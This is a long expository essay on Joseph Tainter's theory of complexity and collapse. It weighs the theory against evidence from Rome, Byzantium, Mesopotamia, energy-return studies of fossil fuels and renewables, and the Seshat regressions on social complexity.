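Tainter replies that both revolutions began as responses to shortage. In England, a growing population cleared the forests until there was no longer enough wood for heating, cooking and manufacturing. People turned to coal reluctantly, because it was dirty and cost more to obtain and distribute. As miners used up the shallow seams they dug deeper, the mines flooded, and engineers developed the steam engine to pump them out. Cheap energy came after the shortage. But the shortage explains only why people began to burn coal. The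 scale of the revolution that followed depended on how much coal there was and how useful the engines turned out to be, and a similar shortage in a country without coal could not have had the same result.

Tainter also sometimes overstates how closely problems are linked to energy use. He argued in 2009 that conservation could not last because each new problem would raise resource use again. But when asked in 2022 whether societies could solve problems without more energy, he said that legislatures often leave a problem unsolved or pay for a solution by cutting something else. An essay published by Resilience accepts most of his framework but argues that a society could choose to simplify.

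Some added complexity saves energy. Tainter's example is the American landing in North Africa in 1942, for which the army shipped 500,000 different kinds of item. Crews had loaded them haphazardly, so the troops had to unload nearly everything to find what they needed. Tainter calls the shipment complicated but not complex, because it lacked organisation. Planning the loading so that the cargo needed first came off first would have taken some time and made the operation more complex by his definition, but it would have saved a great deal of work on the beaches.

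### How population joins the two routes

One of Tainter's arguments against surplus energy as an explanation for complexity is that surpluses seldom last. He draws on the economist Kenneth Boulding's reading of Malthus, in which any improvement in living standards lets the population grow until people are as poor as before. A surplus that disappears within a few generations seems unlikely to drive the whole growth of complexity.

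*The Nexus of Population, Energy, Innovation, and Complexity* (Taylor and Tainter, 2016) uses this argument to link the two theories. When energy is readily available, populations grow fast, and dense populations cause what archaeologists call scalar stress, the strain of coordinating more people. Societies respond with more complex ways of supplying food, keeping order and providing security. These raise the energy needed per person, which pushes people to produce more.

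Growth in numbers alone makes a group harder to coordinate. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk or settle a quarrel, while 100 people form 4,950. If the 100 divide into ten groups of ten, and only the heads of the groups deal with each other, the number of links falls to 495. Ten people now have a special role, and everyone else has to accept decisions made through them. The group has become more complex in Tainter's sense because it needed a way to manage its growth.

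If the village with the doubled harvest uses the grain to raise more children, it will eventually need someone to assign fields and judge disputes. The extra energy comes first, but the problems of a larger population cause the complexity, so both accounts are partly right. In this way, cheap energy can raise complexity without anyone deciding to spend the surplus on officials.

The evidence for a feedback loop between energy, population and complexity is suggestive. In *Human Evolutionary Demography*, DeLong (2024) reports that total human energy use has, on average, grown at least as fast as population. According to Taylor and Tainter, energy use in the United States peaked in the 1970s at about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day, roughly a hundred times what a person needs to eat. Growth on this scale fits the loop, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that richer people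 consume more. The link through population growth works best for agrarian societies, where extra food soon led to more people. It explains less about rich countries with low birth rates, where institutions can keep multiplying while the population barely grows.

### Measuring the benefit

The "benefits" axis of Tainter's curve has no unit. This matters most for ancient societies, which left no statistics on patents or life expectancy. If a historian infers from a collapse that the returns on complexity must have fallen, the theory cannot then explain the collapse. Our Finite World's *Tainter's Law* (2011) raises the related concern that Tainter borrowed diminishing returns from economics and that his theory still needs a physical mechanism to explain them.

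The Chacoans of New Mexico, one of the three main cases in Tainter's book, show how a measure independent of survival might work. From about AD 900, communities at different altitudes around Chaco Canyon traded food, since their crops ripened at different times and seldom failed together. One shared administration also required far fewer resources than hundreds of separate arrangements between villages. If each community's harvest fails one year in five, independently of the others, two communities' harvests both fail in 4% of years, and three communities' harvests all fail in 0.8%. The second community therefore lowers the risk of total failure by 16 percentage points, and the third by only about 3. Adding a community with the same climate as an existing member doesn't lower the risk.

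According to Astral Codex Ten, the great houses at the centres of these communities stood an average of 54 kilometres apart by the year 1000, and later only 31. Tainter infers that the later members added little variety to the network, which had broken up by about 1200, perhaps after a drought. Archaeologists could test this inference without relying on the network's collapse as evidence, by comparing the rainfall and crops of early and late members. Even if the comparison supported Tainter, it would not show how much of the collapse was due to poor returns and how much to drought.

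Another difficulty with treating societies as problem solvers is that some do not solve their problems. Tainter doubted that a complex society would do nothing while its resources ran out. Jared Diamond, in the passage reproduced in RealKM's *Collapse*, starts from that doubt and asks how a society could fail to recognise large problems or act on them. A society that never responds to its problem doesn't move along Tainter's curve, so its collapse would need a different explanation.

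### Whether innovation renews the curve

Tainter's 1988 book includes a second version of the curve, in which a new technology or energy source raises returns again. But he replies to optimists that innovation has diminishing returns too. Doubling the steam engine's efficiency in the twentieth century would have saved much less fuel per engine than a 10% improvement in the eighteenth. Taylor and Tainter extend the point to innovation in general and doubt that innovation can offset resource depletion forever.

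The economist W. W. Rostow drew a curve for each branch of science in which the marginal return first rises and then falls, much as in Tainter's theory, but he held that the return for science as a whole keeps rising. Steam engines had less and less room for improvement, for example, but people also invented electric motors. Falling returns in old fields do not show whether a new field will open in time or what resources it will require.

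Tainter also draws on William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who argued that using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper and so raises total consumption. This is a reason to doubt that technology will reduce resource use. But it is not evidence that returns to complexity must fall, since a society that uses more coal because each ton does more work may be better off.

Allowing the curve to move makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute. In 2006 Tainter described three outcomes of long-term problem solving: collapse, recovery through simplification, and continued growth in complexity sustained by new energy. Together they cover almost anything a society might do. A society that kept adding complexity for centuries with no new energy and no decline in what its institutions delivered would count against the theory. To recognise such a case, researchers would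 have to agree beforehand on how to measure both its complexity and what its institutions deliver.

### Whose problems complexity solves

Many anthropologists hold that states arose so that a ruling class could keep its privileges. On this view, much of what Tainter calls problem solving is one group's way of controlling another. Tainter replies that his theory applies whether complexity serves the public or an elite. In both cases, people adopt complexity to address problems they perceive, and it can come to require too many resources for the benefits it brings.

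The reply allows the theory to remain neutral, but a single curve cannot describe a society whose members share the burdens and benefits unequally. If a palace guard takes 10 sacks of grain from the farmers and is worth 3 to the ruler, the society loses overall, but the ruler gains and will therefore keep it. Tainter remarked in 2009 that people usually prefer someone else to pay for complexity. Where they can arrange this, a society may become much more complex than is best for it, even without an arms race or a run of bad luck.

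Unequal burdens therefore help explain why societies overshoot, but they also suggest a different explanation of collapse. Luke Kemp's chapter in a volume described in P2P Foundation's *How Worlds Collapse* argues that the diminishing returns are those from extraction, and that inequality and hierarchy make societies fragile. If Tainter is right, a society whose rulers share its burdens and benefits fairly should still become fragile as its problems accumulate, whereas Kemp's account implies that it should last longer than an unequal society with the same energy and number of institutions.

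## Rome and the difference between high and low energy gain

In Tainter's theory of problem solving, societies first become more complex and then search for the energy to support that complexity. In 2003 he and three co-authors, including the ecologist T. F. H. Allen, considered how the kind of energy a society uses affects its organisation, and proposed twelve hypotheses about high-gain and low-gain systems. High-gain systems use concentrated sources that are easy to tap, such as a shallow coal seam, while low-gain systems use dispersed sources that take more effort to gather, such as the small surpluses of thousands of peasant farms. Real societies can fall anywhere between these extremes.

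### Why dispersed energy needs organisation

Suppose a ruler captures a granary holding 1,000 sacks of grain and uses 50 sacks to feed the soldiers who take it. The gain is 20 to 1, and the ruler needs almost no administration. The next year there is none to capture, so the ruler taxes 10,000 households half a sack each. This raises 5,000 sacks, but the assessors, clerks, carters and guards eat 2,500 of them. The gain has fallen to 2 to 1, yet the ruler nets 2,500 sacks instead of 950, and the government has become much more complex.

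Tainter and colleagues propose these contrasts, among others:

| | High gain | Low gain |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Concentrated, often newly tapped | Dispersed, or the poorer remains of an old source |
| Use | Wasteful | More efficient per person, though the total may be larger |
| Organisation | Takes little effort | Takes costly effort to gather the energy |
| New levels of hierarchy | At the top | In the middle, such as tax officials |
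| Duration | Often short | Often long |
| Disturbance | Recovers from all but extreme shocks | Small changes to critical parts can disrupt it |

Industry is their example of a new level at the top. Farming continued, but farmers in rich countries came to depend on industry's machines and fuels.

If these hypotheses are right, the most burdensome kind of complexity may appear when cheap energy runs out, because people then have to organise work that the rich source had made unnecessary. Under Premise 1, complexity should grow while energy is cheap. The hypotheses only partly contradict this, since a rich new source also brings new organisation at the top. In the example, the total amount of grain also rose while the gain fell. The ruler needs clerks for taxation, but can feed them only because 5,000 sacks come in. Abundance may therefore still support complexity after the energy has stopped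 being cheap.

Tainter and colleagues found a similar pattern in ants that grow fungus for food. Ants of the genus *Myrmicocrypta* grow it largely on insect droppings, a rich material. They live in colonies of about 100 and forage no more than 1.5 metres from the nest. Ants of the genus *Atta* cut leaves, which are poorer but plentiful. Their colonies can number in the millions, with specialised types of worker and trails up to 65 metres long. But droppings are also scarce, so *Myrmicocrypta* colonies may be small because there isn't enough to feed more ants. The two genera are also separate lineages, so comparing them doesn't show how a single colony responds to a shortage. Beavers are a closer parallel to a society that uses up its best resources. A colony eats the wood beside its pond first, then builds more dams and digs canals to reach trees farther away.

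Whether a system counts as high-gain or low-gain depends partly on the period and the comparison. American oil is high-gain compared with farming, but later wells are low-gain compared with the first ones. Tainter (2010), in *Integrating economic gain in biosocial systems*, argues that each low-gain phase starts with a burst of high gain, and that the same behaviour can have several valid interpretations. Unless historians measure the gain, they could fit almost any case to the hypotheses.

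### Rome's move from plunder to taxes

Roman conquest paid for itself for a long time. Defeated peoples supplied the treasure and some of the soldiers for the next campaign, and by 167 BC the government could stop levying domestic taxes while the empire was still expanding. Although treasure isn't energy, it buys grain and labour, and it represents the surplus of many past harvests, much as coal holds the sunlight of many past years. Tainter and colleagues therefore treat the late Republic as a high-gain phase. They argue that the sudden wealth also disrupted republican government, which gave way to a permanent emperor and court, a new top level of government.

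Rome could take each conquered treasury only once. Afterwards it had to govern and defend the province, sometimes for centuries, with taxes on what farmers could spare each year. These taxes barely covered ordinary government, so wars and disasters left emperors short of silver. In AD 64, Nero faced a war with Parthia and the rebuilding of Rome after the Great Fire. To make more coins from the same amount of silver, he cut the silver content of the denarius, the main silver coin, from 98% to 93%, according to the figures that Tainter and colleagues use. Two centuries later it was 1.9%. In 212, the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to all free men in the empire. Labyrinth's *Resource Depletion and the End of Empires IV*, from a classics newsletter, interprets this as a way to tax more people.

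Between 235 and 284, Rome had 26 legitimate emperors and perhaps 50 usurpers, and in the 260s the empire shrank to Italy, the Balkans and North Africa. Diocletian and Constantine then rebuilt it around an army twice as large as before. Diocletian introduced Rome's first budget. Officials recorded the empire's people and land by household and field, and each year they calculated the tax rate needed to raise the planned revenue. Villages were liable for their members' taxes, and leading citizens were liable for shortfalls in their cities. The government also made many occupations hereditary. Taxes apparently doubled between 324 and 364.

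In this account, the tax system damaged the farms that supported it. If 100 farms owe 10 sacks each and 20 of them fail, the other 80 must pay 12.5 sacks each to raise the same 1,000, so more of them may fail. Many peasants fled to powerful landowners who could defy the tax collectors. According to Tainter and colleagues, a third to a half of the arable land in some provinces was deserted by the late empire. In 476, mercenaries whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

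### How well Rome fits the theory

Low gain began long before the large bureaucracy. Tainter and colleagues date the low-gain phase from the first emperors, about three centuries before Diocletian. According to Sarris (2014), in *Urban and Rural Economies in the Age of Attila*, the early empire left much of its administration and taxation to city councils, and greatly increased the number of state officials only after the military crisis of the third century. Rome had lived on taxes for centuries with a fairly small central government. The councils were also a form of organisation, but many of the eastern cities were older than Roman rule. War explains the timing of the new bureaucracy better than the fall in gain, although low gain helps explain why the government found the bureaucracy so hard to pay for.

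The coins are also a poor measure of energy gain. For *The Denarius in the First Century*, Butcher and Ponting drilled into the cores of coins to avoid the surface layers, which contain extra silver. They found that Nero reduced the denarius to about 80% silver, not 93%, but raised it to about 90% before the end of his reign. Domitian restored pure silver in 82 but lowered it to 90% a few years later, and Trajan returned it to 80% in 100. In *The Metallurgy of Roman Silver Coinage*, Butcher and Ponting accept that the silver content fell over the long run but criticise histories that show an almost continuous decline. They also consider whether emperors sometimes debased coins to supply enough money for trade, not just to cover deficits.

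Rome also debased its coinage during the conquests. According to Archaeology Magazine's *Does Composition of Roman Coins Reflect Currency Crisis?* (2022), denarii were pure silver before 90 BC, but within five years, after a period of war, some contained 10% copper or more. The government later restored their purity. A fall in silver content can therefore indicate a temporary emergency even while an empire is still gaining treasure from conquest.

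Historians have also challenged the picture of a ruined countryside. Sarris finds growing populations and towns across much of the fourth-century empire, and more and larger villas from Britain to Sicily. Towns in frontier regions such as north-western Gaul did decline, which he attributes mainly to military insecurity. Lewit (2004), in *Villas, Farms and the Late Roman Rural Economy*, surveyed the archaeology of the western provinces and disputed that there was a dramatic decline between the third and fifth centuries. Whittaker (2014), in *Agri Deserti*, questions the view that farmers deserted more and more land from the third century to the sixth. Roman law called land "deserted" when no one paid tax on it, so people may still have farmed some of it.

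Prosperous villas don't prove that peasants were doing well, though. *Territorial changes in the rural world* (2023), a study of north-east Spain, found that people abandoned many small sites from the late second century onwards, while production became concentrated in a few large villas. The abandonment began about a century before Diocletian's taxes. Sarris also describes large estates taking over more land and the law binding farm workers to them. In Egypt's Great Oasis, papyri re-examined in Bagnall and Caputo's *The Great Oasis in the Later Fourth Century* (2021) show that tax returns were falling by the year 368, and the pottery suggests that fewer people lived there later. Some regions clearly lost farmers and taxpayers, but the evidence does not support a general collapse of farming before the western empire fell.

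The eastern half of the empire is the most useful comparison because it had the same enlarged government, yet it survived the fifth century and was strong enough in the sixth to reconquer North Africa and most of Italy. Diocletian's reforms therefore cannot have made collapse inevitable. The east had a stronger urban economy, and Sarris finds further growth there while towns in the north and west stagnated. This fits the idea that a society with more surplus can support more complexity, but differences in military pressure would also help explain why only the west fell. Other historians emphasise different causes, and Harper (2016) gives the environment a leading role.

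### The energy balance of a Roman farm

Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian political scientist, estimated the energy that Roman farms produced, using calculations that the energy analyst Karen Frecker made for his book *The Upside of Down*. In *Colosseum Project Walkthrough*, Homer-Dixon (2017) estimates that building the Colosseum took about 44.7 billion kilocalories of food and fodder over five years, three quarters of it for oxen. About 55 square kilometres of farmland could supply this, with half of the land lying fallow each year. Homer-Dixon's *Colosseum Calculation Assumptions* (2017) indicates that the estimate leaves out planning and administration, the activities that matter most for a theory of complexity.

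The farm figures are more useful here than the total for the building. After spoilage, seed and the workers' own food are subtracted, a hectare of wheat left about 10.5 times as much energy as its workers ate. The ratio for alfalfa, which fed the oxen, was about 27. These ratios treat seed as a loss. Treating it as an investment lowers the energy gain of wheat to about 4.6.

The wheat estimate assumes farmers harvested ten grains for each one they sowed, a yield that the Roman writer Varro reported for fertile regions such as Etruria. It also counts food for the workers but not for their families. The table below adds a field with half the yield, and includes three relatives per worker who eat as much as the worker but do no field work.

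| Thousand kilocalories per hectare sown | Ten grains per seed | Five grains per seed |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 3,960 | 1,980 |
| Rot and vermin | −1,188 | −594 |
| Seed for next year | −396 | −396 |
| Food for farm workers | −206 | −206 |
| Food for their relatives | −619 | −619 |
| Left for taxes, towns and armies | 1,551 | 165 |

Halving the yield cuts the surplus by almost 90%, because the families still need the same amount of grain for food and next year's seed. A tax that farmers on good land could easily pay might therefore ruin those on poor land. But these estimates don't cover changes in Roman farming over time, so they can't show whether its energy gain declined before the empire fell.

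The Roman examples help separate a government's energy gain from that of the whole society. When Rome seized a treasury, its government gained a lot of purchasing power for little effort, but the Mediterranean as a whole produced no more energy. Doubling a tax likewise doesn't change how much a farm produces for each hour of work. Rome is therefore better evidence about how a state organises its revenue than about how a whole society responds to cheap energy.

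### Byzantium and Mesopotamia

When the Byzantine government lost much of its revenue in the seventh century, it simplified the state instead of expanding the tax system. Tainter argues that paying soldiers mostly in land turned them from consumers of the empire's wealth into producers, and that they fought better because they were defending their own farms.

The reform also removed some of the need to gather dispersed energy. Suppose a soldier needs 10 sacks of grain a year, and collecting and transporting taxes uses up half of what farmers pay. Farmers must then pay 20 sacks to support one soldier, but none to support a soldier who grows his own food. A low-gain source therefore needs less organisation if people use the energy close to where they produce it. The simple contrast between high-gain and low-gain systems leaves out this option.

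Some of the simplification was forced. According to Sarris, Constantinople depended on grain that the state shipped from Egypt and would have had to shrink without it. Arab armies took Egypt, and the city did shrink in the seventh century. The empire also nearly fell anyway. An Arab force besieged Constantinople for more than a year in 717–718, and if it had succeeded, the same reforms might now look like the last stage of a collapse. The empire recovered slowly and did not reach the Danube again until the early eleventh century. Byzantium shows that a society can survive with less complexity, but we can't tell from this case how much the reforms contributed to its survival.

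In Mesopotamia, the Third Dynasty of Ur and later the Abbasid Caliphate expanded an existing source of energy, irrigated farming, and average yields fell under both. Falling average yields alone do not show that irrigation had become a bad investment. If 100 hectares yield 10 sacks each and the state irrigates another 50 that yield 5 each, the average falls from 10 sacks to 8.3 while the total harvest rises by a quarter. To calculate the energy gain, a historian would also need to know how much work went into farming the land and maintaining the canals.

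The two cases also may not count as collapses in Tainter's own sense, because he usually excludes conquest. Elamite invaders took Ur, and the Mongols captured Baghdad, the Abbasid capital, in 1258. Poor harvests may have made both states easier to defeat, but the fall in yields does not show that either would have collapsed without an invasion.

### Whether renewable energy is low-gain

Tainter and colleagues assumed in 2003 that wind, wave and solar power yield little net energy compared with fossil fuels. They described a possible future in which small communities or households produce their own energy, cities decay as more people move to the countryside, and living standards probably fall.

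Many published figures seemed to support their assumption, with fossil fuels above 25 and renewables often at 5 or 10. But Brockway, Owen and Brand-Correa (2019), in *Estimation of global final-stage energy-return-on-investment for fossil fuels*, pointed out that the high figures for fossil fuels applied at the point of extraction. Analysts compared the energy in crude oil at the wellhead with the energy used to get it there, while for a solar panel they compared its electricity with the energy used to make and install it. Brockway told Eos, a science magazine, that this was "like comparing apples and pears". Crude oil still has to be refined and delivered, and the engine that burns it loses most of its energy as heat.

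Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024), in *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, compared the energy people get as heat, light and motion. Fossil fuels had an average gain of about 8.5 when they reached users in 2020, but only about 3.5 after losses in engines, boilers and other devices. These figures imply that users turned about 41% of the delivered energy into useful energy, though electrical devices waste much less.

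A renewable source can therefore match fossil fuels with a lower delivered gain. Investing one unit of energy in fossil fuels yields 3.5 useful units, or 3.09 after subtracting the 0.41 useful units that the invested energy could have provided. If electrical devices are 86% efficient, which is consistent with the results of Aramendia and colleagues, a wind farm with a delivered gain of x yields 0.86(x − 1) useful units after the same subtraction. This equals 3.09 when x is about 4.6.

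| Fossil fuel | Gain in use | Delivered gain at which wind or solar matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Average mix | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Oil products | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| Coal | 7.2 | 9.0 |
| Gas | 9.5 | 10.6 |

The median published gain is 11.4 for solar panels and 23.6 for wind, so both exceed every figure in the last column. The result depends on what people use the energy for, because fossil fuels are much better at heating buildings than at moving cars. To match fossil fuels for low-temperature heating, wind or solar would need a gain of 14.3, which is above the median for solar panels. But if heat pumps replaced most low- and medium-temperature heating, renewables would need an average gain of only 2.2 across all uses.

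Storage lowers the energy gain of wind and solar. Aramendia and colleagues tested eight energy plans for the European Union, France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which between 7% and 30% of wind and solar output goes into storage. Both sources still had a higher gain than the average fossil mix in every plan, but solar often had a lower gain than coal and gas. In Beck's model of a supply built only from wind and solar, the gain with seasonal hydrogen storage may be above or below the 4.6 needed to match fossil fuels, and with 24 hours of batteries it is well below that level.

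The comparison also depends on how analysts count the fuel that energy companies burn themselves. Aramendia and colleagues treat it as an investment, whereas Norway and Cavalié prefer to treat it as a production loss. With the same efficiencies as above, fossil fuels would need a delivered gain of about 23 to match the median solar panel. Energy used on site makes up roughly two thirds to four fifths of the investment, so leaving out the companies' own fuel could raise the gain of fossil fuels above 23 and put them ahead of the median panel.

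Other choices have smaller effects. The studies of wind and solar may miss some of the energy used in their supply chains. If the true investment were a third higher, the median solar gain would fall from 11.4 to about 8.6, still well above 4.6. The figures for fossil fuels also leave out the energy needed to build refineries and other equipment, so they overstate the gain from fossil fuels. On present evidence, wind and solar are not generally low-gain sources as Tainter and colleagues assumed, although a reliable supply from wind and solar alone might be.

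These measurements also give mixed evidence on whether industrial societies have been losing their energy gain. The gain of delivered fossil fuels fell from about 9.6 in 1971 to 8.5 in 2020, but their gain in use rose from about 2.9 to 3.5 because devices became more efficient. A rapid move to renewables could temporarily reduce the energy available, since most of the energy invested in a panel or turbine is used before it produces any. The figures Aramendia and colleagues use imply that solar installations take 0.7 to 3.1 years to return that energy, and wind installations 0.9 to 1.9 years.

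The 2003 hypotheses link low gain to dispersed energy, but wind and sunlight are dispersed and can still have a high gain. Grid operators have to coordinate many separate wind and solar sites as the weather changes. If this takes more organisation than running a few coal plants, the reason would be where and when the energy arrives, even if the energy is cheap.

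## Statistical tests of whether surplus raises complexity

Rome, Byzantium and Mesopotamia faced wars and disasters that make it hard to isolate the effect of energy. But premise 1 is a claim about what usually happens, so researchers can also test it by comparing many societies. They need a score for complexity, a measure of surplus energy, and a way to tell which rose first.

### Why the score must leave energy out

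Some indices cannot test whether surplus energy raises complexity because they include energy in what they measure. The historian Ian Morris's index of social development adds together energy capture per person, the size of the largest city, war-making capacity and information technology. This suits Morris's aim of comparing East and West over thousands of years. But using the index as evidence that energy causes development would be circular, because an increase in energy capture raises the score even if nothing else in the society changes.

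If an index adds up four uncorrelated components that vary equally, each component has a correlation of 0.5 with the total and seems to explain a quarter of its variation. If energy were one of the four, a researcher would find a clear relationship between energy and the index even if energy had no effect on the other three. White's law has the same problem if its measure of cultural development includes a society's machines and fuels.

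### The Seshat regressions

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested 17 possible causes of complexity against each other. They used the Seshat databank, which records more than 100 characteristics of 373 societies between 9600 BC and AD 1900. The data cover 35 regions, and for each region they used whichever society held it at each century mark. The Konya Plain in Turkey, for example, belonged in turn to the Roman and Byzantine Empires, the Sultanate of Rum and the Ottoman Empire, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations*.

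The study gives each society three scores:

- Scale combines population, territory and the size of the largest settlement on a logarithmic scale. A score of 3 corresponds to about 1,000 people and a score of 6 to about a million.
- Hierarchy is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the settlement pattern.
- Government is the share of 11 features that the society had, including full-time bureaucrats, professional soldiers, a formal legal code and courts.

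None of these scores includes energy. But Scale measures size, which tends to rise with the harvest, so Hierarchy and Government are better evidence about complexity in the sense of differentiation and organisation.

Two of the 17 predictors concern farming: the yield of the main crop in tonnes per hectare, and the number of years since farming became common in the region. Others represent rival theories based on irrigation, trade, public works, class divisions, human sacrifice, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and war. Each predictor can be in or out of a model, which gives up to 131,072 combinations. Turchin and colleagues ranked these by how closely they fit the data, with a penalty for each extra predictor.

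The method, dynamic regression, predicts a region's score from its own score and the values of the predictors a century earlier. A predictor therefore gets credit only if it helps to forecast something that the earlier score does not. The researchers also checked for influence from nearby regions and from regions with related languages. Their best model for Scale was:

Scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × Scale − 0.04 × Scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

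The last variable is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry and 2 for a society with both. An extra tonne per hectare adds 0.10 to the next century's Scale, equivalent to a population about 26% larger. Gaining both iron and cavalry adds 0.32, equivalent to doubling the population.

These effects build up because each century starts from the score that the last one reached. The negative squared term slows growth as societies get larger, so Scale eventually settles. For a society with a yield of one tonne and 2,000 years of farming, the equation implies that an extra tonne would eventually raise Scale by about 0.6, which means roughly four times the population. Iron and cavalry would raise it by about 1.5, or roughly thirty times the population. These figures are approximate because the published coefficients are rounded. About half of the change from iron and cavalry would come within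 three centuries. This fits the record that Turchin and colleagues describe, in which very large empires appeared in the main regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry.

The table gives the p-values for the four predictors that performed best. A p-value below 0.05 means that chance alone would produce an association this strong less than one time in twenty.

| Predictor | Scale | Hierarchy | Government |
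|---|---|---|---|
| Crop yield per hectare | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Years since farming began | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | not significant |
| Variety of military technology | not significant | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Iron and cavalry | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

All the effects were positive, and no other predictor had a consistent effect. Romain Wacziarg, an economist who worked on the study, told UCLA Anderson Review that the strength of the military variables surprised the team more than the role of farming did.

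The best models account for 89–92% of the variation in the three scores, partly because complexity usually changes slowly and last century's score is a good forecast of this century's. Without the past scores, the figure falls to 58–71%. Choosing the best models from so many combinations also makes their p-values too low. The result for iron and cavalry is strong enough to hold up despite this, but the result for yield and Scale may not be.

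The regressions also support one part of Tainter's theory, that societies become more complex to solve the problem of hostile neighbours, but they give little support to the other kinds of problem solving. Population did not help to predict later Hierarchy or Government, which counts against the idea that crowding forces a society to add institutions. Models that combined farming with public works, trade and similar functions also fitted much worse than those that combined it with war. The result for war is consistent with Tainter's own example of European warfare, in which states added soldiers and taxes because their rivals did.

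Turchin and colleagues examined 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BC and looked for the first state in each that covered at least 100,000 square kilometres. The most common delay between farming and such a state was about two thousand years, and 23% of the regions had not developed one by AD 1500. They conclude that rising farm productivity was necessary for the growth of complexity but not sufficient. However, their sample is weak evidence that it was necessary, because it leaves out many of the fishing societies that developed hierarchies without farming, including those of the Northwest Coast.

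### What crop yield measures

The study's yield variable is the output of the main carbohydrate crop per hectare per year, according to *blossoms through time*, Complexity Science Hub's visual guide to the research. This is different from surplus per person. Suppose 150 people harvest 100 tonnes from 100 hectares. The population then grows to 400, and by weeding and manuring more carefully they harvest 200 tonnes from the same land. The yield has doubled from 1 to 2 tonnes per hectare, but food per person has fallen from 0.67 to 0.5 tonnes. If each tonne also takes more work, the energy gain has fallen too.

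Boserup's account of farming predicts this pattern, so the yield variable could rise while energy becomes harder to obtain. Its positive effect supports the idea that more food per hectare, and the dense population it feeds, makes complexity more likely. This is close to Darmangeat's suggestion that density mattered more than productivity. The result is not evidence that getting food with less work has the same effect.

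The yields are also partly reconstructed. For each region, Seshat's researchers estimated how farming methods, climate and crop breeding changed output over time, then used historical yields to convert the results into tonnes. The variable leaves out firewood, pasture, animal power, wind and water.

The military variable may capture some of that missing energy, because horses turn grass, which people cannot eat, into fast transport. Turchin and colleagues note that the Aztecs, who had to move troops and supplies on foot, controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, a tiny area by the standards of Eurasian empires. They also note that iron tools raised harvests. The effect of "iron and cavalry" may therefore include an effect of energy, and the researchers could not separate the two technologies because they spread together. Very large empires followed cavalry after a fairly regular interval,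 but the interval after iron varied much more, so better farm tools probably don't explain the whole effect, though better transport still might.

### Objections to the Seshat results

Turchin expanded the argument in a 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, which drew several critical reviews. In *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, the economist Galor (2026) argues that regressions of this kind cannot show that war causes large-scale cooperation. Societies that were already good at cooperating would have been more willing to fight and more likely to win. Using war in one century to predict institutions in the next doesn't remove the problem, because the ability to cooperate lasts for centuries and could have produced the wars first and the institutions later. Galor also points to survivorship bias, since societies that war destroyed left fewer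 records than those it strengthened.

In their 2022 study, Turchin and colleagues argue that complex states cannot have caused the invention of mounted warfare, because it was invented by stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas and spread from there. But complex states may have influenced where it spread. Turchin and colleagues mention that Chinese empires went to great lengths to obtain enough horses. A poorly organised neighbour might have been unable to do the same.

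Galor's argument also applies to farming. A people with a lasting talent for organisation might improve its fields first and its government later, and the regression would wrongly attribute the change in government to higher yields. The study also found that more specialised government led to somewhat higher yields later. Part of the link between energy and complexity therefore runs from institutions to energy, as Tainter expects.

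Another concern is the handling of missing evidence in the Seshat databank. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the field that models history mathematically, and found that 38 of them engage with Seshat. They describe a 2019 letter in Nature that used Seshat data and reported that complex societies came before moralising gods. Critics showed that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the researchers had recoded them as evidence that such gods were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result, and the letter was retracted in 2021.

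The 2022 study handles most gaps better, by filling them with many plausible values and checking how the results vary. For military technology, however, it counts a weapon as absent if there is no evidence that a society used it. Complex societies tend to leave more texts and larger archaeological sites, so they could seem to have had more kinds of weapon partly because we know more about them. The separate data on the spread of iron and cavalry are less affected by this problem and give the stronger result.

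Turchin and colleagues suggest that the Incas could build the only very large empire in the Americas because they had llamas to carry goods. Scheidel (2026), who is otherwise sympathetic to the project, replies in *Toward a New Universal History?* that llamas do little to explain an empire so large and diverse. In *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, Nikolay Kradin, who worked on the 2022 study, compares the book's conclusions with other databases, notably one on chiefdoms at the University of Pittsburgh. He concludes that the evidence supports a complex and variable picture of how states formed, which fits poorly with a model that explains most of state formation by farming and war.

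### Cereals or productive land

In *The Origin of the State*, Mayshar, Moav and colleagues (2019) reject the surplus theory more directly, arguing that hierarchy grew where people depended on food that was easy to seize. Cereals ripen in a short season and people must store them for the rest of the year, so a tax collector knows when to come and what to take. Grain also keeps well and carries a lot of energy for its weight. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, rots soon after harvest and is about 70% water, so a village could grow more than it needs and still have little that a distant ruler could use.

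They also argue, much as Darmangeat does for hunter-gatherers, that a society with nothing to spare can still support a lord. Suppose 100 farmers harvest 1,000 sacks of grain a year and each needs 10. A lord starts taking 100 sacks a year, and hunger reduces the number of farmers to 85. Each remaining farmer has more land, so the harvest falls only to 950 sacks. The farmers eat 850 and the lord takes 100. The lord's claim created the surplus, which reverses the order in premise 1.

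Testing the theory required separating crop type from land productivity, so the researchers compared how many calories each area could produce from cereals and from roots or tubers. In the example below, productivity is the yield of the better crop.

| Area | Potential from cereals | Potential from tubers | Productivity | Advantage of cereals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| B | 10 | 14 | 14 | −4 |
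| C | 5 | 2 | 5 | +3 |

If surplus causes hierarchy, area B should be the most hierarchical and area C the least. If easily seized crops cause it, area A should be the most hierarchical and area B the least, even though B has the best land.

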